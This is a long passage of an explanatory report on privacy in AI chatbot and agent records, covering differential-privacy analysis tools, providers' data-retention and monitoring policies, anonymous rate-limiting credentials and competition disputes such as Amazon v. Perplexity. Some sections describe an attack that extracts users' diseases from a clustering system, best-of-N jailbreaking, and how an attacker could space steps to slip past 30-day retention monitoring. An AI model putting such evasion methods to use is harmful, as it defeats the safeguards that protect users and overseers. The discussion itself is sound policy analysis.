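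The attack in *CLIOPATRA* was a harder test. Against Urania with a privacy budget of 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attacker named were correct, compared with 100% against Clio under the same conditions. With a budget of 50, the attacker was right every time when the system used Qwen models. Urania's privacy guarantee only limits how much one conversation can change the results, and with a budget of 25 or 50 the limit is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. Knop and Liu (2025) therefore overstate the guarantee in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* when they write that it makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data.

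### Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations

A Google study published in November 2026 used a far smaller privacy budget, at most 0.04 with δ = 0 for all its published statistics together. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations, containing over 5.2 million prompts, in which people had created or edited images with Gemini over 90 days in early 2026. The researchers used Urania to sort the conversations into about 800 clusters, such as restaurant menu design and pictures of people in Brazil football shirts, without looking at any images or individual prompts.

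Large datasets make small privacy budgets more practical, because the amount of noise needed to hide one conversation does not grow with the size of the dataset. Clusters in the study averaged about 2,500 conversations. An error of 25 would change a count of that size by 1%, but would make the count for a cluster of 30 meaningless.

The study also included each conversation at random, which strengthens the guarantee as long as nobody knows which ones were chosen. If each conversation has a probability q of inclusion, an analysis with budget ε has an effective budget of

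ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With q = 1% and ε = 1.6, for instance, this is about 0.039. Random sampling makes planting chats harder for the same reason, but here it contributes to a proven limit.

The noise did prevent Tucker-Ray and colleagues from precisely comparing how people worded their prompts in different categories. Although their system had a mathematical guarantee, they also removed clusters of fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution, much as Clio filters out small clusters.

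### One conversation or one person

The budget of 0.04 applies to one conversation, but many people have more than one. If someone had ten in the dataset, the limit on what the results could reveal about that person would be ten times as large, because removing them from the data means removing ten conversations one after another. The factor for one conversation is e^0.04, or about 1.04. For ten it is e^0.4, or about 1.49:

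| A person's conversations in the dataset | ε for that person | Largest factor | Most an observer who started at 50% could believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 60% |
| 25 | 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 100 | 4 | 54.6 | 98% |

These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be much lower. Ten conversations about unrelated images might together reveal very little. But the guarantee is weakest for the people who use a chatbot most, and an agent that runs on a schedule could add a new session every hour. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem for Urania.

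Google's system for analysing AI features on people's devices originally had the same limitation. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain that its guarantee applied to a single upload from a device, and that they planned to make the protected unit more flexible. Slides published by the computing association USENIX in June 2026 give a budget of 1 per user for one part of the process, discovering which labels appear in the data. For anyone with more than 25 conversations, a budget of 1 per user is stronger than 0.04 per conversation, even though the number is larger.

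That system also protects data before publication by processing the uploads inside sealed hardware, where even Google can't read them. Outsiders can check which software has access. Urania limits only what the published results reveal, so a provider that uses it may still hold every conversation on its servers.

### Finding trends and tracing abusers

Noise works well for trends because a trend does not depend on any one person. In the venue example, each of the 400 venues receives 1,500 messages. A provider could publish a noisy count for each venue with a privacy budget of 0.04 per session. Because one session can add to three counts, the noise would average about 75 messages, or 5% of each venue's count. The overload would still be obvious, and nobody could tell from the published counts whether Priya had contacted a particular venue.

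An abuse investigation, by contrast, needs a result that depends heavily on what one account did. Suppose a provider wants a system that flags a guilty account 99% of the time, based on evidence in a single conversation. With a privacy budget of 0.04, the system would also have to flag that account at least 95% of the time if the conversation had never happened, since 99% ÷ 1.04 is about 95%. If the evidence were spread over ten conversations, the figure would still be 66%. Either way, the system would be useless for deciding whom to ban. Chen and colleagues likewise limit SHIP to questions about a whole dataset, because retrieving individual records is inherently harder to reconcile with privacy.

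Investigators could still detect a pattern from noisy counts. Noise averaging 25 conversations would barely change a count of 500 near-identical spam conversations, although it would usually hide a ring with only ten. But to close the accounts involved, staff would need exact records of who sent what, which is why Anthropic's enforcement runs of Clio keep the link to accounts.

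## Records kept on users, and limits that need no such records

Systems that cluster conversations and systems that add noise to counts both start with the full text. Someone has to hold that text while the analysis runs, and often keeps it for some time afterwards.

### What an agent's record contains

A chatbot's record contains what the user typed and what the model answered, and an agent's record also contains whatever the agent opened. Suppose Priya lets her agent search her inbox for the guest list for a party, and it reads 60 emails, including one from her cousin Ravi saying he may miss the party because of chemotherapy. Ravi has never used the agent, but his illness is now in its transcript, along with other guests' addresses and some receipts that matched the search. An agent that works by looking at the screen also sends the provider pictures of anything else the user has open.

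ConductAtlas compares successive versions of Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, anything Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's "Inputs", and some connections stay open until the user turns them off. The policy makes users responsible for having the authority to grant this access, so Ravi's privacy depends on Priya. Ravi could ask for the record to be deleted only if he knew it existed.

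Many people could be in Ravi's position. If one in ten of the 200,000 users in the venue example let an agent read replies from 40 guests, the records would contain messages from up to 800,000 people who had not used the agent.

### How long providers keep the records

Anthropic publishes its data retention periods in *How long do you store my data?* for personal accounts and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses. OpenAI publishes its retention periods for the API in its developer documentation.

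| Records | How long the provider keeps them |
|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| The same, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years in training systems, with identifying details removed |
| Claude for Work and Claude for Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days |
| Conversations that Anthropic's systems flag | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the safety scores |
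| OpenAI API, logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it |
| OpenAI API, saved data of hosted agents | Until the customer deletes it |

Anthropic's pages are not fully consistent about API data retention. *API and data retention*, which covers models released as recently as November 2026, says the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except with its most capable models.

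The two-year retention period for flagged conversations can also apply to honest users, because a flag can be wrong. In the earlier example of a rare offence, a detector flagged about 5,000 honest accounts and 99 guilty ones. If the provider kept the text behind every flag, nearly all of the records it keeps longest would come from honest people.

### What zero data retention covers

Under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, the provider does not store a business customer's inputs and outputs, but its systems still process the text to generate a response, and automatic filters can check each request. Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

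Without stored text, a provider cannot go back and compare requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A filter that checks each attempt on its own treats the attack as 300 separate requests, each of which will probably fail. It could catch the attack by counting each account's suspicious requests, without storing any of their text, but only if someone had already decided what to count.

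Whether an agent can run under ZDR depends mainly on who hosts it:

| Agent | Eligible for ZDR? |
|---|---|
| Deployer runs the loop and the tools, using a Claude Opus model | Yes |
| The same, using a Claude Fable or Mythos model | Only under the special arrangements described below |
| Anthropic hosts the sessions (Claude Managed Agents) | No, unless the customer hosts them itself |
| Deployer's agent runs code in Anthropic's containers | Not for that feature, which can keep data for 30 days |
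| Deployer runs the loop on OpenAI's Responses API | Yes, with some exceptions |
| OpenAI hosts the agent through its agents API | No |
| Agent on a personal Claude or ChatGPT plan | No |

These rules follow from technical need, since a hosted session has to be stored somewhere, and do not depend on how much an agent can affect other people. Anthropic's tools for operating a browser or a computer are eligible for ZDR because the deployer's own machines carry out the clicks. A deployer could therefore send all 15,000 of its venue enquiries through an exempt agent, while a hosted agent that only tidies spreadsheets leaves a full transcript. Neither company appears to publish the share of its agent traffic that is exempt.

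### How the exemption changed in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic narrowed the exemption by requiring 30 days' retention for Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and create elevated risk if misused. The list now includes versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The rule also applies when customers reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform the records stay with the cloud company. Customers with ZDR could keep it for other models, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic did not extend the requirement to its latest Opus model.

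OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in August. Software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests, which stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert. A second option stores the text with OpenAI but encrypts it with keys only the customer holds.

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and opened a public beta in late November. Prompts and responses from Fable and Mythos models must still be stored for 30 days, but eligible customers can keep them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of this data. If it finds a possible problem, both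 the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic cannot open the conversations that triggered it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the alerts contain no prompts or responses.

Anthropic calls this a form of ZDR because the company itself stores nothing. Ordinary ZDR left no text to scan, so the change makes the exemption from monitoring much narrower for the strongest models than it was before June. Some eligible customers still have ordinary ZDR on Fable models for internal applications while they move to the new system, and Anthropic can authorise others individually.

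OpenAI may also withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. This withdrawal can take two forms. In the first, OpenAI keeps encrypted records that only software reads, unless the law requires otherwise. In the second, which OpenAI uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

These systems could catch an attack spread over one customer's sessions, but they would find the venue example harder to catch. If the 40 deployers each hold their own records and the software scans each store separately, it finds at most 38 messages to a venue in any one of them. It would have to send the provider a count for each venue before anyone could see that the total was 1,500. These counts would reveal little about any individual, but they would show the provider which businesses each customer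 deals with. Both companies describe alerts about misuse and about agents that exceed their instructions, but neither describes measuring the load on outsiders.

### Who else can reach the records

Once a record exists, the provider cannot always decide what happens to it. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. That obligation ended in September, but in November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The preservation order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had not stored their text.

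Moving the records to a customer's cloud account changes who receives a court order for them. A court that cannot get a bank's transcripts from Anthropic could ask the bank, which would have at least 30 days' worth under the new system.

Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy allows it to share personal data with police, other authorities and third parties. According to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic must believe in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to comply with the law, prevent serious harm, address illegal activity, or enforce its terms and protect people's rights and safety. Only the first depends on a legal demand, so Anthropic can also report something on its own initiative.

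Employers can also see some usage data, including transcripts, through Anthropic's Compliance API. For agents that run on employees' own machines, such as Claude Code, Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default, compared with the 30 days that caused the dispute over Covered Models. Organisations can set a shorter or longer limit.

Access by the provider's own staff is more restricted. For customers who had ZDR before the June change, Anthropic says that none of its staff can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. OpenAI also uses outside reviewers. According to its list of subcontractors, the reviewers' systems receive content only when something has been flagged, and keep samples only during the review.

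### The argument over keeping records

Anthropic makes the fullest case for retention in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it cannot be enough. It adds that some attackers use credentials stolen from honest businesses. In that case, retention protects the customer, who may not know that someone else is using its account.

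Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This makes it less likely that the safety argument was a pretext. OpenAI agrees that the problem exists. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

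The best-documented objections come from regulated businesses. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Many of these customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety. For them, even a careful reviewer at Anthropic is an unauthorised reader. They may also have to tell all their customers about each new company that stores their data.

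A broader objection is that nobody can guarantee a record kept for safety will be used only for safety. The New York Times case is good evidence for this, since OpenAI had not kept those chats to help a newspaper prove copyright infringement. Banks can negotiate where their records go, but Ravi has no say in where his go, even under the new arrangements.

Strict retention rules may also reduce what providers can see. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that more companies are looking to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. A company that runs a model on its own computers leaves no records with any provider.

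The disagreement is now mostly about whether a provider needs to read the text or only needs a verdict on it. A verdict is probably enough for known patterns, such as repeated jailbreak attempts, but it is less useful for new ones. When Anthropic's staff found a cluster of accounts asking for keywords on one topic, they had to examine the accounts to learn that it was a spam operation. If only the customer can open the conversations, the provider must rely on the customer to investigate. A bank whose password someone has stolen will want to do so, but a customer that is running the attack itself will not.

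It is also unclear how much difference 30 days makes. Neither company appears to have published how many attacks it found only because it had stored the text. An attacker could wait more than a month between steps so that no two were in the records at once, though this would slow the attack considerably. On present evidence, scanning records that the customer controls seems a reasonable compromise for large companies. But it requires a cloud account and a security team to respond to the alerts, which Priya does not have.

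### Tokens that the issuer cannot trace

A website that only wants to cap how often each person uses it does not need to know who they are, so it could accept anonymous credentials. The identifiers that deployers attach to requests also leave out names, but they link all of a person's requests together.

The simplest version uses tokens that each work once. Privacy Pass, a protocol that an IETF working group develops, creates them with blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. The toy RSA key from the section on signed requests can show how. Its public key is 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. Priya's software picks a random serial number, here 4, and a random number to disguise it, here 2:

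1. The software calculates 4 × 2³ mod 33 = 32 and sends 32 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs it with the private key: 32⁷ mod 33 = 32. (The two numbers match only by coincidence.)
3. The software divides the result by 2 to get 16.

This works because (4 × 2³)⁷ is 4⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. Dividing the result by 2 therefore gives 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, the signature the issuer would have produced for 4 directly. The issuer saw only 32, which could also have come from a serial number of 5 disguised with 7, so it cannot tell which serial number it signed.

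To use the token, Priya's software gives the site the numbers 4 and 16. The site checks that 16³ mod 33 = 4 and that nobody has used serial number 4 before. If the issuer gives each user 100 tokens an hour, nobody can make more than 100 requests an hour. Even if the site and the issuer compare their records, they cannot work out which user used which token.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) identifies three drawbacks of these tokens. Each token adds about half a kilobyte of data, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. A user cannot safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare serial numbers and link the visits. A site that detects an attack cannot cancel the attacker's remaining tokens.

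### One credential, N uses

The Privacy Pass working group is also drafting an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential, or ARC. The issuer grants one credential, and the holder can then use it up to N times at each site that can check it. The holder's software keeps a secret number k, which the issuer has certified without seeing. For each visit the software picks a counter i, from 0 to N − 1, that it has not yet used at that site. In simplified form, it then calculates a tag:

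tag = T^(1 ÷ (k + i))

T is a number that depends on the site. In a toy version, all tags are remainders after dividing by 23, and "1 ÷ (k + i)" means the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k + i and divided by 11. Suppose k = 4 and N = 4, and that T is 2 for one venue and 9 for another:

| Counter i | k + i | 1 ÷ (k + i) | Tag at first venue | Tag at second venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
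| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2³ → 8 | 9³ → 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 2⁹ → 6 | 9⁹ → 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2² → 4 | 9² → 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 2⁸ → 3 | 9⁸ → 13 |

The first venue records the tags 8, 6, 4 and 3. With the enormous numbers that real credentials use, nobody without k could tell that these came from one person, or connect them with the tags at the second venue. If Priya reuses an old counter for a fifth visit, her software produces a tag that the venue already has, and the venue refuses it. If she uses a new counter, i = 4, the tag is new but the counter is too high.

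To stop her from using a counter that is too high, or from inventing a tag, the software attaches a zero-knowledge proof that a certified secret produced the tag and that the counter is between 0 and 3. The proof shows the site that both statements are true and reveals nothing else. The software can prove the counter's range by showing that the hidden counter is the sum of two hidden binary digits, each 0 or 1, with the first counted double. The highest possible sum is 3, so no such proof exists for 4. Cloudflare describes this method for proving that an account has enough credit, and noted in October 2025 that ARC did not yet include it. Without it, the site has to see the counter.

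Issuing an ARC credential for 1,000 uses took Cloudflare's server 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 of the faster kind of single-use token. But checking each use took 0.74 milliseconds with ARC and 0.057 with a token. Issuing and checking all 1,000 uses therefore takes about 741 milliseconds of server time with ARC and 156 with the tokens. ARC's main advantages are that it works at several sites and that the user contacts the issuer only once.

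A related design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, gives the holder a hidden balance. After each request, the site issues a new credential with a lower balance, without learning the balance itself. The site can deduct more for a suspicious request, or stop the holder by not issuing a new one. However, an agent has to finish one request before it can start the next, whereas ARC allows many at once.

### How agents could use them

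*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies ARC to automated clients. An organisation called an attester checks each client against a published policy and gives it a signed statement. The client then proves to a website, in zero knowledge, that it holds the statement, and the site issues an ARC credential. The proof includes a number that stays the same for one client at one site during a set period, so the client can't collect a second credential by asking again.

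Cloudflare suggests that the company running the agents could be the attester, since its users already log in. In the earlier example, a few resellers on a ticket site crowded out the ordinary users who shared their provider's quota. With this arrangement, the site could cap each user itself, without knowing who the resellers were or relying on the provider to restrain them.

Parts of this technology are already in wide use. According to Mozilla's *PACT*, Apple has used Privacy Pass tokens since 2022 to let people with approved devices skip some website checks, and the search company Kagi uses them for private searches. Rate-limited credentials for agents still exist only as drafts and demonstrations. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has not had significant security analysis, and Cloudflare's demonstration gave an agent three credits to use for fetching a pizza menu.

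Kagi's approach suggests that an AI provider could also sell credentials for a given number of requests, then answer those requests without knowing which customer sent them. That would protect users from some of the risks of stored records, but the provider would still receive the text, and Priya's requests would name her mother. In the designs for agents, the credential hides the user only from the website and does not change the provider's records.

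### What a cap cannot show

Anonymity prevents investigations like those Anthropic carries out with Clio. Rescorla and Barnes state that their system cannot support lists of banned clients or audits of a particular client's behavior. A site could notice 500 near-identical bookings, but it could not tell from the credentials whether they came from 500 people or from a few who had each used their allowance many times. It also could not block the people responsible without blocking everyone else. Holders can also pool their credentials to get around a limit.

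Neither credentials nor per-account limits would have reduced the venues' workload. A venue does not need credentials to count the total and refuse the excess.

A limit per person also works only if each person gets one credential, so someone has to check who is asking. Rescorla and Barnes mention possible requirements such as being a registered company or paying $100. Mozilla suggests a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account. The issuer will probably keep a record of who qualified, though it cannot see what they do afterwards. It can refuse people who fail the check, as with the identity checks some providers now require.

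Mozilla's proposal, which it began sketching with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others in May 2026, would let many organisations vouch for people and let each site choose which organisations to trust. The site would learn that one of them had vouched for a visitor, but not which one. This protects the visitor's privacy, since a token traceable to a particular organisation would reveal that they had an account there. But it makes an organisation that vouches carelessly hard to identify. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would show a site how much abuse comes through each organisation, and warns that without enough information sites may accept only a few established organisations, which would become gatekeepers.

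## How monitoring and agent identity affect competition

A provider that monitors agents for overload and misuse also learns about its customers' businesses, and it may sell products that compete with theirs. A website that can recognise agents can block those of a competitor. Monitoring and agent identification also have good uses, so remedies have to limit how companies use them.

### What a provider learns about its customers

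Suppose one of the 40 deployers in the venue example is a start-up that sells a party-planning app. Its provider could learn a lot about the start-up from records it keeps for other reasons:

| Record | Why the provider needs it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and tokens | Billing and rate limits | How fast the start-up is growing, and when it is busy |
| End-user identifiers | Tracing abuse | How many users it has and how often they return |
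| Instructions and tool definitions | Running the model and detecting misuse | How the product works, including features still in testing |
| Recipients of messages | Limits for each destination | Which venues and suppliers it deals with |

The provider can learn from the first of these records without reading any conversations. If the start-up's traffic doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 requests a day in a month, the provider may know before the start-up's investors do. A zero-data-retention contract would not hide the growth, because the provider still has to count requests to charge for them.

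The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in January 2024 that a company selling access to models could infer its customers' scale and "precise growth trajectories" from their use of its API. It added that companies that break their privacy commitments to customers may be liable under the laws it enforces. That protection depends on what the provider has promised.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers that they will not, by default, train models on their inputs and outputs. But a provider can count requests or group them by topic without training on them. Both companies have published aggregate findings about business use, Anthropic from a million tool calls on its API and OpenAI from its enterprise customers. Anyone can read those findings, so the greater competitive risk comes from detailed breakdowns that stay inside the company.

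Model developers face a similar risk from their suppliers. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Alphabet's partnerships with Anthropic. *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the cloud companies gained access to information such as development methods, chip designs, and customer and revenue numbers. They could use this information to build competing models and apps. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, said such partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition".

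The staff report did not find that any of the companies had broken the law. It shows that a deployer can have two suppliers to worry about, the model's developer and the cloud platform that sells access to it. According to the FTC, Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to a range of models through their cloud platforms, and DoorDash built a voice assistant on models it accesses through Amazon's platform.

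### Conflicts over coding tools

Makers of coding tools have particular reason to worry. Cursor and Windsurf built their products on models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, which then released coding agents of their own.

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was buying the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice in the industry.

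These disputes show that a provider may cut off a competitor, but they are not evidence that a provider copied one. Proof of copying might be an internal message in which a manager chooses a feature because a customer's API traffic showed that people wanted it. No such evidence about a model provider appears to be public. A customer may reasonably be suspicious when a provider releases a similar feature, but the provider could have got the idea by trying the customer's product or reading its reviews.

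Enforcement can also serve commercial interests. Anthropic forbids competitors from training models on Claude's outputs without permission, so it has to look for customers who may be building rival models. When it closes such an account, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the reason was safety and how much was competition.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

The closest precedent is Amazon, which runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also competes with them as a retailer. In April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data about individual sellers to develop own-brand products, although company policy forbade it.

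The European Commission began investigating Amazon in July 2019. In November 2020 it announced its preliminary view that Amazon had used sellers' non-public data, including orders, revenues and visits to their offers, to guide its own retail decisions in France and Germany. The Commission found that this data went straight into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business, so it could influence a decision without any employee looking up a particular seller.

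Amazon disagreed but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in December 2022. For five years, Amazon may not use non-public data from sellers' activity in its competing retail business. The ban covers employees and automated tools, and an independent trustee monitors compliance. Because the case ended in commitments, the Commission never decided whether Amazon had broken the law.

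The EU's Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, turned this idea into a general rule. Under Article 6(2), companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" may not use their business users' non-public data to compete with them. The rule explicitly covers aggregated data, so a gatekeeper could not avoid it by clustering a customer's conversations before giving the results to its product team. But the rule applies only to the services for which the Commission has designated the company. The 2022 text lists cloud computing and virtual assistants as types of service, but has no separate entry for access to AI models.

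### When a ban on using the data helps

In a simple model, banning a platform from using its customers' data can either encourage or discourage new products.

Suppose a deployer is considering a product that would earn v if nobody copied it. After launch, the provider can make a copy at cost c, and the copy would take half of v. If the provider can use the deployer's data, it knows v and copies the product when

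v ÷ 2 > c

Under a ban, the provider knows only the average value of v for products of that type. It then copies all of them if half the average exceeds c, and none of them otherwise. With a copying cost of $1 million, two types of product would fare as follows:

| | Long shot | Modest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| What it could earn | 10% chance of $10 million, otherwise nothing | 80% chance of $4 million, 20% chance of $1 million |
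| Average without copying | $1 million | $3.4 million |
| Provider copies, with the data | Only the successes | Only the $4 million products |
| Provider copies, under a ban | None | All |
| Deployer's average, with data use allowed | $0.5 million | $1.8 million |
| Deployer's average, under a ban | $1 million | $1.7 million |

The ban doubles a deployer's expected return from a long shot. A long shot that costs $700,000 to develop is worth building only under the ban. For the modest improvement, the ban slightly reduces the expected return, because the provider also copies weaker products that it would otherwise leave alone. A modest improvement that costs $1.75 million to develop is then no longer worth building.

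The model leaves out the benefit to customers if a copy lowers prices. It also assumes that the deployer cannot switch to another provider and that the provider has no other way to find out which products succeed.

### How far the comparison holds

An AI product's success is often public. Muse became the top free app in Apple's US App Store a week after launch, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, so competitors could see its popularity without private data. A ban protects a deployer better while its product is still small, or if the deployer sells to a few businesses and publishes no figures.

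AI may also make copying cheaper, which would weaken a ban. If the cost of a copy fell from $1 million to $400,000, the provider would copy every long shot even without data, because its average gain of $500,000 would exceed the cost. The deployer would then expect $500,000 with or without the ban.

A model provider can see more than a marketplace can. Amazon can see from sales data which products people buy. A model provider can also see a deployer's instructions and tool definitions, which can show how the deployer's product works and make it easier to copy. This is the best argument for stricter rules on AI providers.

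Deployers can probably leave a provider more easily than sellers can leave Amazon. A seller who leaves loses access to Amazon's shoppers, whereas a deployer finds its own customers and can send requests to another model. Intermediaries such as Vercel make switching even easier. Splitting traffic among providers doesn't hide much, though. If a deployer divides its requests equally among three, each can still see the growth rate.

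### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon is also a party to the main dispute over whether a website may choose which agents to admit. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for users. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

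Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity's Comet created security risks by covertly entering customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*.

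In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

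The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August in a decision that depended on how Comet works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. They also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

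The judges limited their ruling to these anti-hacking laws and the facts before them. A company might still be liable if its own servers contacted Amazon directly, as they could when it hosts the agent's browser. A hosted agent can sign its requests more easily than one on a user's computer, but under this reasoning the company may have less protection from the anti-hacking laws. A company worried about lawsuits could therefore prefer to run agents on users' computers, where requests are harder to sign.

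Websites can still enforce their terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to LinkedIn's case against hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles. In 2022 hiQ won an appeals ruling on the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman worries that if users are the ones accessing sites, they could face serious liability for failing to check whether each site allows their software. He accepts that site operators need some power to exclude visitors to fend off hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more than they need.

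The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported the latest decision on 1 December. A federal judge cut some of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

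### Why Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September 2026, without waiting for the courts, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

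Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it believes should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It follows part of this principle with its own Buy for Me tool, which buys from other companies' sites and, according to Amazon, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep competitors out, because it has its own shopping assistants in the store from which it excludes Muse and tried to exclude Comet.

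The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and three other groups argued in a brief supporting Perplexity's appeal that this power harms shoppers. They noted that Amazon's assistant Rufus covers only products sold on Amazon, while an independent agent can compare prices across shops. They also cited an estimate that undermining flight comparison sites had let airlines raise some fares by more than 20%, costing travellers $7.3 billion a year.

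That estimate concerns comparison websites. It shows how exclusion can raise prices, but not how much blocking AI agents would cost. The immediate effect is probably small, since TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* notes that people rarely buy through agents yet and mainly use them to research products. Blocking could matter more if agents become a common way to shop and each large store admits only its own agent.

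The Muse case also shows that a large site can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself. Small sites have fewer ways to do this, so they have more to gain from signatures. But a shop could use signatures to exclude one company's agent while admitting its own, even if both cause the same load. A regulator could compare how a site treats agents that create similar traffic, although differences in security or refund rates might justify some unequal treatment.

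### Cloudflare as a gatekeeper

An agent that one shop excludes can still visit others, but a decision by Cloudflare can affect it on many sites at once.

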